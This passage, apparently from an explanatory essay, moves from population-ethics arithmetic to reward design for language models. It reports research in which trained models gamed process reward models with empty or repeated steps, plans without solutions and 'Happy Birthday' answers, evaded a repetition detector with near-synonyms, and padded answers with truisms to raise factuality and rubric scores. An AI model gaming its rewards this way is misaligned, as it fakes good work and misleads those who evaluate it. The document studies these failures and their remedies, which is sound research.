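Rejecting the total view isn't enough to avoid this conclusion, because two modest premises also lead to it. Under the Mere Addition Principle, a world of 100 people at welfare 80 doesn't become worse if 10,000 people at 0.5 are added without affecting anyone already there, because the added lives are worth living. A world of 10,100 people all at 1.3 has a higher total and average than this enlarged world, and perfect equality, so it seems clearly better. It must then also be better than the original 100 people at 80. As Arrhenius notes, anyone who rejects the conclusion has to give up one of the two premises.

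### Average welfare

The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by giving up the Mere Addition Principle. Adding 100 people at welfare 60 to 100 people at welfare 80 lowers the average to 70, so on this view the addition makes things worse. In *Population axiology*, Greaves finds this puzzling, since the added people hurt nobody and are "if anything glad to be alive".

Adding one person at −20 instead lowers the average only to about 79. On the average view, adding one miserable life is therefore better than adding a hundred good ones. Arrhenius calls this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion. Adding a miserable life can even count as an improvement on this view. If two people have a welfare of 6 and −14, adding a third at −2 raises the average from −4 to about −3.3.

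The average also depends on people whom a decision can't affect. Blackorby and colleagues adapt an example of Parfit's in which a parent can either spend money on a disabled child or have a second child. The parent's welfare is 6 in both cases. If the parent spends the money on the disabled child, that child's welfare is 5. If the parent has a second child instead, the disabled child's welfare is 0 and the second child's is 6. Suppose the average also includes Euclid, who is long dead. If his welfare was 4, the average is 5 with one child and 4 with two, so on this view the parent should help the first child. If his welfare was −10, the averages are 1/3 and 1/2, so the parent should have the second.

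### Critical levels

The critical-level view subtracts a baseline α from each person's welfare. Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson derived this family of views in *Social criteria for evaluating population change* (1984). In *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (1995), Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert studied populations whose members differ in birth date and lifespan.

With α at 30, each life at 1 counts as −29, so no number of them can outweigh the ten billion excellent lives. But the baseline also brings back the Sadistic Conclusion, because adding four people at 10 lowers the value by 80, while adding one person at −30 lowers it by only 60.

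A population just above the critical level can still have the higher value if it is large enough. With the same α, 100 people at 80 have a value of 5,000, and 5,100 people at 31 have a value of 5,100. Greaves describes the resulting dilemma. If α is low, lives just above it are barely worth living and the Repugnant Conclusion nearly returns. If α is high, adding people whose lives are fairly good often lowers the total value.

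Blackorby and colleagues accept this drawback because a fixed critical level means the parent's decision does not depend on Euclid. They showed that, given some basic conditions, critical-level views are the only ones on which the ranking of two worlds does not depend on unaffected people's welfare or on whether those people ever existed. Some of these views transform each person's welfare before adding it up, much as a scorer might square each unit's grade. The earlier argument about separate deliveries led to a baseline for a similar reason.

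They also built a version that avoids both conclusions, although they define the Sadistic Conclusion by comparing whole populations instead of additions. This version uses the critical-level formula when average welfare is above α, average welfare when the average is between 0 and α, and total welfare when the average is below 0. However, it again lets Euclid's welfare change the parent's choice.

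### Variable value

Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, starts from the thought that extra people matter more when there are few people than when there are many. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng later gave this a precise form by multiplying average welfare by

f(n) = 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹

where k is between 0 and 1. The sum never exceeds 1 / (1 − k), which is 10 if k is 0.9. However many people live at a welfare of 1, the value of their world therefore stays below 10, and a single person at 100 outranks them all.

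With k at 0.9, the critical level is about 5 percent of the average for a population of one, 44 percent for ten people and 97 percent for fifty. As the population grows, the view moves from close to the total view to close to the average view, so it takes on the average view's faults. In a small case from Arrhenius, one person has a welfare of 100, and we can add either two people at 1 or one person at −1. The first addition gives 2.71 × 34, or about 92, and the second gives 1.9 × 49.5, or about 94, so on this view it is better to add the unhappy person.

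Changing the curve doesn't help much. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga proved that for a large class of variable-value views, under a mild condition on what happens in the limit, avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests* (2024) also shows that two leading variable-value views are almost the same as the total view if adding people is to count as good in even a few undemanding cases and the world's past and future population is plausibly large.

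### Six conditions that cannot all hold

Arrhenius proved in 2000 that this isn't just a matter of finding a better formula. His theorem concerns any ranking of all possible populations by welfare alone, and it shows that no such ranking can meet six conditions:

1. If two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
2. If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone already there, it is at least as bad to add more people who are worse off still.
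3. For some number n, adding n people with very high welfare and one with slightly negative welfare is at least as good as adding n + 1 people with very low positive welfare.
4. Some population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare, however large. (This rules out the Repugnant Conclusion.)
5. Adding people with positive welfare is never worse than adding people with negative welfare. (This rules out the Sadistic Conclusion.)
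6. A population with perfect equality is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with a lower average, if everyone's welfare is positive.

To illustrate the proof, let 100 be very high welfare, 1 to 4 very low and −1 slightly negative, and suppose that ten people at 100 are enough for both the third and the fourth condition. (If those conditions need more people, the other numbers grow too.) Each population in this table is then at least as good as the one below it.

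| Population | Why it is at least as good as the next |
| --- | --- |
| 2,020 people at 2 | It is equal, and its average is 2 against 1.98 |
| 20 at 100 and 2,000 at 1 | Adding good lives is never worse than adding a bad one |
| 20 at 100 and one at −1 | Ten excellent lives and one slightly bad one are at least as good as eleven poor ones |
| 10 at 100 and 11 at 4 | Adding the 11 people can't be worse than adding 2,010 people at 3 |
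| 10 at 100 and 2,010 at 3 | |

The reason in the fourth row needs its own argument. Ten people at 100 are at least as good as 2,020 people at 4, because the fourth condition rules out the Repugnant Conclusion. Those 2,020 people are in turn at least as good as ten people at 100 and 2,010 at 3, because their welfare is equal and its average is higher (4 rather than about 3.5). Adding the 2,010 people to the original ten is therefore no improvement. If adding the 11 people were worse than adding the 2,010, it would be bad to add the 11. But then, by the second condition, adding 2,010 people at a lower welfare would be at least as bad, which is a contradiction. So adding the 11 can't be the worse choice.

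The population at the top is therefore at least as good as the one at the bottom. But the first condition makes the bottom one better, because both have 2,020 people and everyone at the bottom is better off than anyone at the top, so the six conditions contradict each other.

The total view violates the fourth condition, while the average, critical-level and variable-value views violate the fifth. A rule based only on the worst-off person's welfare meets every condition except the third, because under that rule no number of excellent lives can outweigh one slightly bad life.

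The proof assumes that any two populations are comparable, meaning that either one is better or they are equally good. Arrhenius admits that the theorem fails without this assumption, but he doubts that anyone who cares only about welfare has a good reason to drop it.

### Accepting the conclusion

Another response is to accept the Repugnant Conclusion, or at least to stop rejecting views because they imply it. In 2021, 29 researchers, including Ng and Greaves, published *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* They agreed that a view can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion, but took no position on whether the conclusion is true.

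Some of them distrust the intuition behind the objection, because people can't picture such large numbers and may mistake a life barely worth living for a bad one. Others read the impossibility theorems as arguments for the conclusion. Zuber and colleagues also point out that the average view has repugnant results when new people are added to a population whose own welfare stays the same. Suppose 1,000 people each have a welfare of −10. Adding ten people at 100 raises the average to −8.9, while adding 100,000 people at 1 raises it to 0.9, so the average view favours adding the 100,000 barely good lives.

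Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't solve the whole problem, though. In *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) proves another theorem, which replaces the requirement to avoid that conclusion with a weaker condition.

### From people to paragraphs

The arithmetic is the same for sentences or kilograms as for people, but many of the moral objections aren't. A sentence has no interests, so leaving it out does it no wrong. (Blackorby and colleagues deny that even people gain by coming into existence, since people who don't exist have no interests either. But once people exist, their welfare matters to them.)

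This makes the Sadistic Conclusion much less troubling for text. Suppose the scorer again uses a baseline of 0.3 to account for the time each sentence takes to read. A misleading sentence of grade −0.3 then lowers the score by 0.6, and four slightly useful sentences of grade 0.1 lower it by 0.8. The four sentences leave this reader worse off than the misleading one does, so the score ranks the two additions correctly.

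The best defence of the total view is that in a world of a trillion barely good lives, each person has a life worth living. This defence also applies poorly to text, because a thousand barely useful paragraphs may all have the same reader, who has to get through every one.

Some formulas that fail for people may therefore work for material. The philosopher Theodore Sider described one in 1991 as a counterexample, not a serious proposal. It sorts the good lives from best to worst and gives each a smaller weight than the one before, such as 1, 0.9 and 0.81. Adding a good life never lowers the value, and the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't follow. But the best-off people count most, so sharing welfare equally makes the world worse. Two people at 100 and 20 have a value of 118, while two at 60 have only 114.

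Sentences have no claim to equal treatment. With a factor of 0.99, the stock of 100 units at grade 0.8 scores 50.7, and no amount of filler at grade 0.2 can add more than 7.3 points. Another 100 good units would add 18.6. Filler that takes no effort to write still raises the score a little, and a writer could also raise it by splitting each good sentence in two if both halves kept its grade.

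## Rewarding the steps of a language model's reasoning

A language model can also increase its total reward by splitting one good sentence into two, if each piece earns a reward. Models that solve mathematics problems usually write out their reasoning in steps before giving an answer. A reward for the final answer alone doesn't show which steps were sound, so researchers have tried rewarding the steps as well.

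### A score for every step

A process reward model takes a problem and a partial solution and estimates the probability that the latest step is correct. An outcome reward model estimates whether the solution as a whole will reach the right answer. Process reward models are good at picking the best of several finished solutions, but using their scores to train a language model is harder.

The simplest training reward adds up the step scores and includes a bonus for the right answer. With scores r₁ to r_K for a solution of K steps, it is

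reward = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K + 5 × (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0)

The sum of the steps' scores is again quantity times average quality, where the quantity is the number of steps, so any added step that scores above zero raises the sum. Each score is an estimated probability, which is practically never zero, so even an empty step adds to the sum. A model that splits a step scoring 0.9 into two steps that each score 0.9 gains 0.9 without doing any more mathematics.

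### Steps with nothing in them

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of this reward's effects in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics questions using the formula above, including its 5-point bonus for a correct answer.

The trained model wrote more and more steps with less content in each, until some consisted of a single word or an emoji. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps, such as "ready" and "nothing", scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The total reward was 146.42, whereas a solution with five perfect steps and the right answer would have received 10.

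At 0.15 points each, 34 empty steps earn more than a correct answer. Before training, the model scored 24.90 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems. Its accuracy fell to 11.16 percent after the first of five passes through the training questions, and training deteriorated further after that. A copy trained on correctness alone reached 30.58 percent. The collapse happened even though the training included the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model.

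The way Gao and colleagues labelled steps may help explain why empty ones scored above zero. To label a step, they had another language model continue the solution from that point eight times, and they counted the step as correct if at least one continuation reached the right answer. Adding the word "ready" after a sound beginning doesn't harm the continuations, so it would usually pass this test.

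### Penalties, averages and a cap at zero

Two common remedies are to subtract a fixed penalty for each step and to divide the sum of the step scores by the number of steps. The fixed penalty deters only steps that score less than the penalty. Dividing by the number of steps gives the average score, which the model can raise by repeating any step that scores above the average.

Gao and colleagues checked this by padding a correct solution to a problem about sharing baseball cards. They added meaningless steps such as "Step done", repeated a step from the middle, or repeated the last sentence, which gives the answer. The version with a length penalty still gave much higher rewards to solutions padded with meaningless or repeated steps. With enough copies of the last sentence, both the penalty and the average gave the padded solution a higher reward than the original.

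Their first repair, called Clip, replaces each step's score r with

min(r − η, 0)

where the threshold η is a baseline. A step that scores above it adds nothing and one that scores below it lowers the total, so no extra step can raise the reward. But a solution with no steps also gets the maximum of zero, which means that only the bonus for a correct answer gives the model a reason to work anything out.

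The second repair, Delta, pays each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets only the reward for correctness. For four steps the process rewards add up to

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + r₃ + 0 = r₁

Every score after the first is added once and subtracted once, so the sum equals the score of the first step, however many steps follow.

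The next table applies these rules to a made-up solution whose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9, and to two padded versions of it. One adds 20 empty steps that score 0.15 each, and the other repeats the last step 20 times at 0.9 each. The table leaves out the bonus for a correct answer.

| Rule | Original | With 20 empty steps | With 20 repeats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 3.2 | 6.2 | 21.2 |
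| Sum with a penalty of 0.3 per step | 2.0 | −1.0 | 14.0 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| Clip with a threshold of 0.7 | −0.1 | −11.1 | −0.1 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The penalty and the average deter the empty steps here but reward the repeats, while neither kind of padding helps under Clip or Delta.

Gao and colleagues trained the same small model with each reward, always in addition to the reward for correctness:

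| Added reward | Accuracy on MATH (percent) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 30.58 |
| Outcome reward model | 30.57 |
| Sum of step scores, after one pass | 11.16 |
| Normalised step scores, after five passes | 12.36 |
| Clip | 30.30 |
| Delta | 30.68 |
| Clip, then Delta | 31.44 |

Both repairs prevented the collapse, but the step scores then helped only slightly. Clip did no better than rewarding correctness alone, and the combination gained less than one point. Across five larger or more specialised models, the combination scored 0.2 to 0.7 points higher than correctness alone on four and 0.4 points lower on the fifth. Differences this small could come from chance variation between training runs.

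Gao and colleagues trained one model with scores they had normalised, or rescaled in a standard way, before adding them. After two passes the model scored 29.66 percent, close to the result for correctness alone, but its accuracy dropped sharply from the third pass on, which shows that a short trial can mislead.

### Riding in circles

Delta resembles an older fix for the same kind of problem. In reward shaping, a designer adds intermediate rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a well-known failure in which a program was learning to ride a simulated bicycle. The program earned a reward for moving towards the goal but lost nothing for moving away, so it rode in circles and collected the reward on every lap.

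Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which intermediate rewards are safe. The designer chooses a potential, a function Φ that assigns a number to each situation, such as the rider's closeness to the goal. The added reward for moving from one situation to the next is then

γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

where γ is the factor by which the learner discounts later rewards. Ng and colleagues proved that adding such a reward never changes which behaviour is best. If γ is 1, the cyclist gains by approaching the goal and loses the same amount by moving away, so a full circle earns nothing. They also proved that no other form of added reward is safe in every environment.

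Delta's differences have this form if γ is 1 and the potential is the step's score with a minus sign. But the proof doesn't fully apply. In shaping, if the potential is zero at the end, all the potentials cancel except the one for the starting situation. The learner can't change that one, so the added reward has the same total for every path. Under Delta, the score of the first step remains, and the model writes that step, so a promising opening can earn up to 1 point by itself. This doesn't outweigh the 5 points for a correct answer.

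During training, each step gets credit for its own reward and all later ones. Under Delta, these add up to the step's own score plus the reward for correctness for every step except the last, no matter how many steps follow. The last step gets only the reward for correctness, so the model still has a slight incentive to write one more step before it finishes.

### Judging a solution by its worst step

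People who use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions usually rate each solution by its lowest-scoring step rather than the sum of its step scores, because one wrong step can ruin a proof. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argued in *Stop Summation* that training should do the same, and called their method PURE.

Under PURE, a solution's value is its lowest step score. Every step up to and including the worst one gets credit for that score, and later steps get none. In the made-up example, the original solution has a value of 0.6. Adding the empty steps lowers it to 0.15, while repeating the last step instead leaves it at 0.6.

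Cheng and colleagues approximated the minimum with a weighted average that strongly favours low scores. Each step's weight is proportional to e^(−r / T), with T set to 0.1. This average can still reward repetition. It gives the original solution 0.65 instead of 0.6, and repeating the last step 20 times raises the score to 0.76, because each repeat still has a little weight.

They tested the method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger model that specialises in mathematics, with a process reward model trained on steps that people had labelled. Before training, the model averaged 39.5 percent on five sets of competition problems. When they trained it on the sum of the step scores, training collapsed at training step 25, and by training step 80 the average had dropped to around 30 percent. Training on the lowest-scoring step alone, without checking answers, gave 49.3 percent, compared with 48.3 percent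 for training on correct answers. It also needed only about 30 percent as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one of the sets.

Combining the step scores with correct answers for a tenth of the problems gave the best result, 53.3 percent. But almost all of its lead over the two other rewards came from one set of 40 problems, on which the combination scored 82.5 percent and the others 60 percent each. On the other four sets, the three averages were within one point of each other. The combination also did best on two other models, by 2.0 and 2.7 points.

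These results come from the best version saved during each run, so they don't show how a run ended. In every experiment where Cheng and colleagues used only the step scores, the model eventually learned to exploit them. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this happened at training step 270, when the process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply.

### Plans, giant steps and "Happy Birthday"

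The models exploited the scores differently depending on how Cheng and colleagues combined them. When the researchers added the scores together, the model learned to plan without solving anything. Asked to calculate a sum of three trigonometric fractions, it wrote seven steps about which identities to use and never put in a number. Planning steps scored higher than attempts at a solution, probably because a vague plan contains little that can be wrong.

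Another failure came from how training compared solutions. In one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted from each step's reward the average reward per step in the model's other answers to the same question. If two solutions had the same process reward, the one with more steps lost more. Their software started a new step at each blank line, so the model stopped leaving blank lines and wrote the whole solution as one step. The process reward model then produced only one score and could no longer score parts of the solution separately. Spreading the comparison over tokens instead of steps removed the incentive to write fewer steps.

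The third failure occurred even with the improved comparison. The model answered mathematics questions with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. A process reward model scores each step without seeing later ones, so its score for an opening remark can't reflect the fact that no solution follows. Rating a solution by its worst step favors such answers, because each further step can lower the minimum score but not raise it.

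Checking a tenth of the answers largely prevented this, since "Happy Birthday" is never a correct answer. But an answer check doesn't prevent padding in a correct solution. In a further experiment, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores. At training step 361, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that still passed the check, and training collapsed four training steps later.

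They then tried giving such solutions no reward, using a program that detected repeated text. The model learned to repeat itself using near-synonyms, which the program did not detect.

### A fixed list of sub-questions

The number of steps matters less if the designer decides in advance which steps earn a reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of process reward models as mixed, but reports a large gain from rewarding a fixed list of steps. The researchers rewarded five milestones on the way to solving one competition problem, which was to count the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy an equation. Before training, their model solved the problem in 3.9 percent of attempts. Training on correctness alone raised this to 10.2 percent, and rewarding the milestones raised it to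 92.2 percent.

This is close to a best case, because Clay and colleagues trained and tested the model on the same problem and wrote the milestones for that problem. Partial credit can still rise without success. They had first trained a second model to avoid the correct answer. When they then rewarded it for reaching milestones, its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it never solved the problem.

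*SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar idea on a larger scale, as the first of two training stages. For each of 2,400 problems, another language model prepared a chain of sub-questions, usually three or four, with answers that a program could check. If the model being trained solved a problem in fewer than half of its eight attempts, it had to answer the sub-questions before the main question.

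A sub-question earned credit only if the model had answered all the earlier ones correctly. The sub-questions were worth up to half a point in total, and the main answer was worth another half point if it and every sub-answer were correct. If the model gets only the third of four sub-questions wrong, the first two earn 0.25 points between them, while the fourth and the main answer earn nothing. More text can't earn more credit because the list of sub-questions is fixed, and a lucky guess after a wrong answer earns nothing.

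On Qwen3-8B-Instruct, this stage raised average accuracy across four sets of mathematics and science problems to 65.86 percent, compared with 55.80 percent for training on final answers alone. Accuracy was 60.19 percent when Liu and colleagues gave credit for each sub-question separately, and 57.63 percent when they showed the sub-questions but rewarded only the final answer. Most of the gain therefore came from the rewards and the required order, rather than from the hints in the sub-questions.

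### A product with bounded penalties

The second stage of SCOPE-RL scores the reasoning in solutions the model writes on its own. A wrong answer earns nothing. If the answer is correct, another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, divides the solution into steps and puts each one into one of five categories. Useful steps advance the solution, mechanical steps only carry out calculations, and redundant steps repeat something already established. Reversions needlessly abandon correct reasoning, and errors are mistakes in a solution that still reaches the right answer. The reward is

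share of useful steps × penalty factor × length factor

The penalty factor is itself a product, with one term for each of the four other categories:

(1 − 0.05 × mechanical) × (1 − 0.20 × redundant) × (1 − 0.25 × reversions) × (1 − 0.40 × errors)

Each word stands for the share of steps in that category. The length factor for a solution of N steps is 1 / (1 + 0.5 × ln(N + 1)).

Suppose a correct solution has ten steps, of which seven are useful, two mechanical and one redundant. The three factors are 0.70, 0.97 and 0.45, and their product, the reward, is 0.31. Adding five redundant steps lowers the factors to 0.47, 0.91 and 0.42, and the reward to 0.18. Most of the loss comes from the lower share of useful steps rather than the penalties.

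Liu and colleagues give two reasons for this form. A short solution could make up for poor reasoning with its length score if the scores were added, and one bad category could reduce the reward to zero if they were multiplied without limits. Here every penalty weight is below 1, so no category can do that. The penalty factor never falls below 0.6, and reaches 0.6 only when every step is an error. But the share of useful steps can fall to zero, so a correct solution in which the grader finds no useful step gets a reward of zero, the same as a wrong answer.

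The formula can still reward extra material that the grader accepts as useful. Adding ten such steps to the example raises the reward from 0.31 to 0.33, because the higher share of useful steps outweighs the drop in the length factor. If every step is already useful, more steps only lower the reward. A correct solution with one useful step would score 0.74, and one with ten would score 0.45. That could again encourage the model to write giant steps, but it couldn't merge steps just by leaving out blank lines, since the grader decides where each step begins and ends.

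Liu and colleagues removed one factor at a time and also tried having the same grader give the whole solution a single mark:

| Second stage | Accuracy (percent) | Useful steps (percent) | Tokens per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65.86 | 60.7 | 6,948 |
| Full reward | 66.35 | 64.5 | 5,815 |
| Without the share of useful steps | 58.81 | 58.8 | 4,281 |
| Without the penalty factor | 60.86 | 61.0 | 5,328 |
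| Without the length factor | 63.33 | 62.4 | 7,882 |
| One mark for the whole solution | 63.98 | 64.1 | 7,277 |

With the full reward, answers were about a sixth shorter than after the first stage alone, and accuracy barely changed. Removing the share of useful steps from the reward left only the penalties and the length factor to distinguish one correct solution from another, and the model produced the shortest and least accurate answers in the table. Removing the length factor instead made answers longer than before the second stage.

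These results support using all three factors together, but they don't test either reason for multiplying them. Liu and colleagues didn't train a model on a sum of the same factors or on a product without the limits, so the argument that their product works better than those alternatives is still untested.

There is better evidence that the solutions themselves improved. Three mathematicians compared 200 pairs of correct solutions, one from SCOPE-RL and one from ordinary training, and a majority preferred the SCOPE-RL solution in 141 pairs. The percentages of useful steps in the table also come from a grader the model wasn't trained against, Gemini-3-flash-preview. That grader agreed with the consensus of two human experts on 88 percent of steps, and the experts agreed with each other on 90 percent. However, this comparison with the experts used solutions written before training, and it didn't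 include GPT-4.1-mini, whose labels determined the reward.

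## Rewarding long answers by facts and checklists

A chatbot asked whether allergies can cause a cough writes several paragraphs, and there is no answer key for them. Researchers therefore grade such an answer by splitting it into claims and checking each one, or by comparing the whole answer with a list of things it should contain. Models have learned to pad their answers under both methods.

### Splitting an answer into claims

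Scoring programs such as FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore work in two stages. A language model rewrites the answer as a list of short claims. A model then compares each claim with Wikipedia pages or search results and marks it as supported or unsupported. If the list has T claims and S of them have support,

precision = S / T

Each claim has a grade of 1 or 0, so precision is the average quality of the claims.

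Deciding how much text counts as one claim is a compromise. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single sentence can mix supported and unsupported information, while the smallest possible fragments often lack the context needed to check them. The choice also affects the score, because precision can change when the same text is divided into claims differently. *Core* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence about Michael Collins, the command module pilot of the Apollo 11 mission. A program can turn it into four claims, each vaguer than the one before, ending with "Michael Collins was a pilot", so the sentence counts four times if it is true.

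### One safe fact

Precision alone rewards saying little, since an answer that states a single correct fact has a precision of 1. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, measured how much precise answers leave out. He asked language models to explain decisions in Formula 1 races, such as when to change tyres, from timing data in the prompt. The data determine every fact a good explanation should contain, so he could also calculate recall, the share of those facts that the answer states correctly.

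In Portuguese, the model grok-4.3 had the highest precision of six models, 0.89, but a recall of only 0.46. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.84, and made almost three times as many claims per answer. A common way to combine the two measures is the F1 score, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is close to the lower of the two when they differ widely. Claude came first on F1 with 0.83, and Grok came last with 0.61. But Grok had the best F1 of the six in English, so leaving facts out isn't a fixed habit of that model. (A content filter blocked 71 of its English prompts, so its English score rests on fewer questions.)

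For an open question, nobody has a full list of the relevant facts. VeriScore instead uses a constant K, the median number of claims that it extracts from answers in the same data set. An answer with K supported claims counts as complete, so with a cap at that point,

recall = min(S / K, 1)

Below the cap, F1 simplifies to 2S / (T + K). Adding a claim that has a probability p of being supported raises the expected score if p is greater than S / (T + K), which is half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.6, for example, any guess with more than a 30 percent chance of being supported is worth including. Above the cap, a new claim helps only if it is more likely to be supported than the average claim already in the answer.

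### True claims that nobody needs

Obvious truths always meet that test. Suppose an answer about a scientist makes 40 claims, of which 30 are correct, so its precision is 75 percent. If the writer adds 20 truisms, such as that she was a person and had a career, 50 of 60 claims are correct and precision rises to 83 percent, although the ten errors are still there.

Whether F1 removes this incentive depends on which claims count towards the score. The table assumes K is 50 and all 30 correct claims are facts the reader wants.

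| Score | Original answer | With 20 truisms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| F1, where any true claim counts towards recall | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| F1, where only wanted facts count towards recall | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| F1, where only wanted facts count towards recall and precision | 0.67 | 0.55 |

A plain count of true claims makes the problem worse, because truisms raise recall as well as precision. Only the last version penalises truisms.

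Jiang and colleagues built Core (no relation to the search-query system CoRe) to discount such claims. It sits between the two stages, after the program has listed the claims and before it checks them. The user or a language model first writes down statements that are true of almost any subject, such as that the person exists or is famous. A trained model estimates how probable each claim in the answer is, given those statements, and the claim's weight is

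weight = −log(probability)

A claim with a probability of 0.99 weighs 0.01, while one with a probability of 0.05 weighs 3. Core then selects the set of claims with the largest total weight in which no claim follows from another. Precision is the share of the selected claims that pass the check. In the example, Core would drop the 20 truisms, and precision would stay at 75 percent.

The weights also discourage listing every alternative. If an answer said that a coin landed both heads and tails, scoring each half separately would give it 50 percent. Core keeps the combined claim, which is the least probable, and gives the answer zero because that claim is false.

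To test this, Jiang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a fairly capable small model, and GPT-2, a much older and weaker one, to write biographies made of obvious or repeated statements. The table gives each model's precision under FActScore, in percent.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral, obvious statements | 83.0 | 36.2 |
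| Mistral, repeated statements | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, obvious statements | 82.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, repeated statements | 35.4 | 5.4 |

Without Core, GPT-2's statements of the obvious score 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary biographies. In another test, the researchers made about half of the supported claims in some biographies false, then added obvious or repetitive sentences. With enough of these sentences, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals under FActScore alone, but never under FActScore with Core.

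All of this text was written to fool the older metrics. The researchers didn't train a model to maximise Core, which would be a harder test. They note that Core can't stop every trick and that it depends on the models that estimate probabilities and compare claims. Core also still measures precision, so an answer with a single informative fact gets 100 percent.

### Adding a count of facts

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used claim checks as a training reward. The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for training. By running the checks in parallel, they reduced this to under five seconds. They expected precision alone to shorten answers, since getting one fact right is much easier than getting fifty right, so their reward also includes a count of supported claims and a check on relevance:

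reward = S / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer, otherwise 0)

The judge is the model as it was before training, which writes its own answer and compares it with the one being judged. The relevance check was a response to an early experiment in which the model, when asked who Leon Wildes was, gave a detailed and precise answer that was barely about him. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, offered to explain immigration law instead, and listed many correct facts about it.

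The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, with different values of the weights λ and μ. The results are averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o, a stronger model, chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
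| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and count | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Adding the count to precision raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but the win rate fell by almost seven points. Chen and colleagues found that the model had added general statements that were true but had little to do with the question.

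The model trained on precision alone also wrote more supported claims than before. The 1 in the denominator, added to avoid dividing by zero, may be part of the reason, because it gives an answer with one correct fact a score of only 0.5 and an answer with thirty correct facts a score of 0.97.

The count probably explains less of the padding than it appears to from the table. For the answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, one more true claim raises the precision term by 0.0064 and, with λ at 0.01, the count term by 0.0003, so about 95 percent of the reward for adding a truism comes from precision. The large difference between the second and third rows may partly be chance variation between two training runs.

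With λ at 0.1, the count matters more, so adding a claim raises this answer's expected reward if the claim is at least 65 percent likely to be true, compared with 73 percent under precision alone. This lower threshold is consistent with the rise in unsupported claims in the last row.

The relevance check restored the win rate, but its reward is simply added to the others, so padding can still outweigh it. About 25 extra true claims make up for losing the 0.1 relevance reward when λ is 0, and about 14 do when λ is 0.1. Chen and colleagues chose precision and relevance without the count for their main model. Because of the cost, they had no human readers check the results, so language models produced both the claim checks and the win rates.

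### Checklists

The relevance check asks for one overall verdict. A checklist, which researchers call a rubric, instead spells out what a good answer to a particular question should contain. Each item has a weight, and a grader, usually another language model, decides whether the answer satisfies it. The reward is

reward = weight of the satisfied items / weight of all items

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies checklists for medical and science questions, which had about 26 items each. Items that reward an answer for containing something make up 90.2 percent of the total weight. Typical ones require an answer to list at least three symptoms or to advise seeing a doctor. Items that require an answer to avoid something, such as medical errors, make up only 8.6 percent. The researchers explain that it is far easier for a checklist's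 author to list the facts an answer needs than all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

This makes the reward almost entirely a measure of recall. An extra sentence can satisfy another item and rarely lowers the reward, so it is worth adding if it has any real chance of matching one. The finite list caps the reward, but the model doesn't have the list when it writes, so its best strategy is to include everything that might be on it.

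### Better graders, longer answers

Some of the unearned reward came from graders' mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, with two graders, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, and checked the results with a panel of three leading models. On medical questions, GPT-4o-mini's grades matched the panel's on 83 percent of the items, and GPT-OSS-120B's matched on 92 percent.

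With the weaker grader, all three panel members rejected 39 percent of the newly credited items early in training and 65 percent by the end. With the stronger grader, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 percent. Both graders gave full credit when an answer met only part of an item, inferred claims that were not in the answer, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one.

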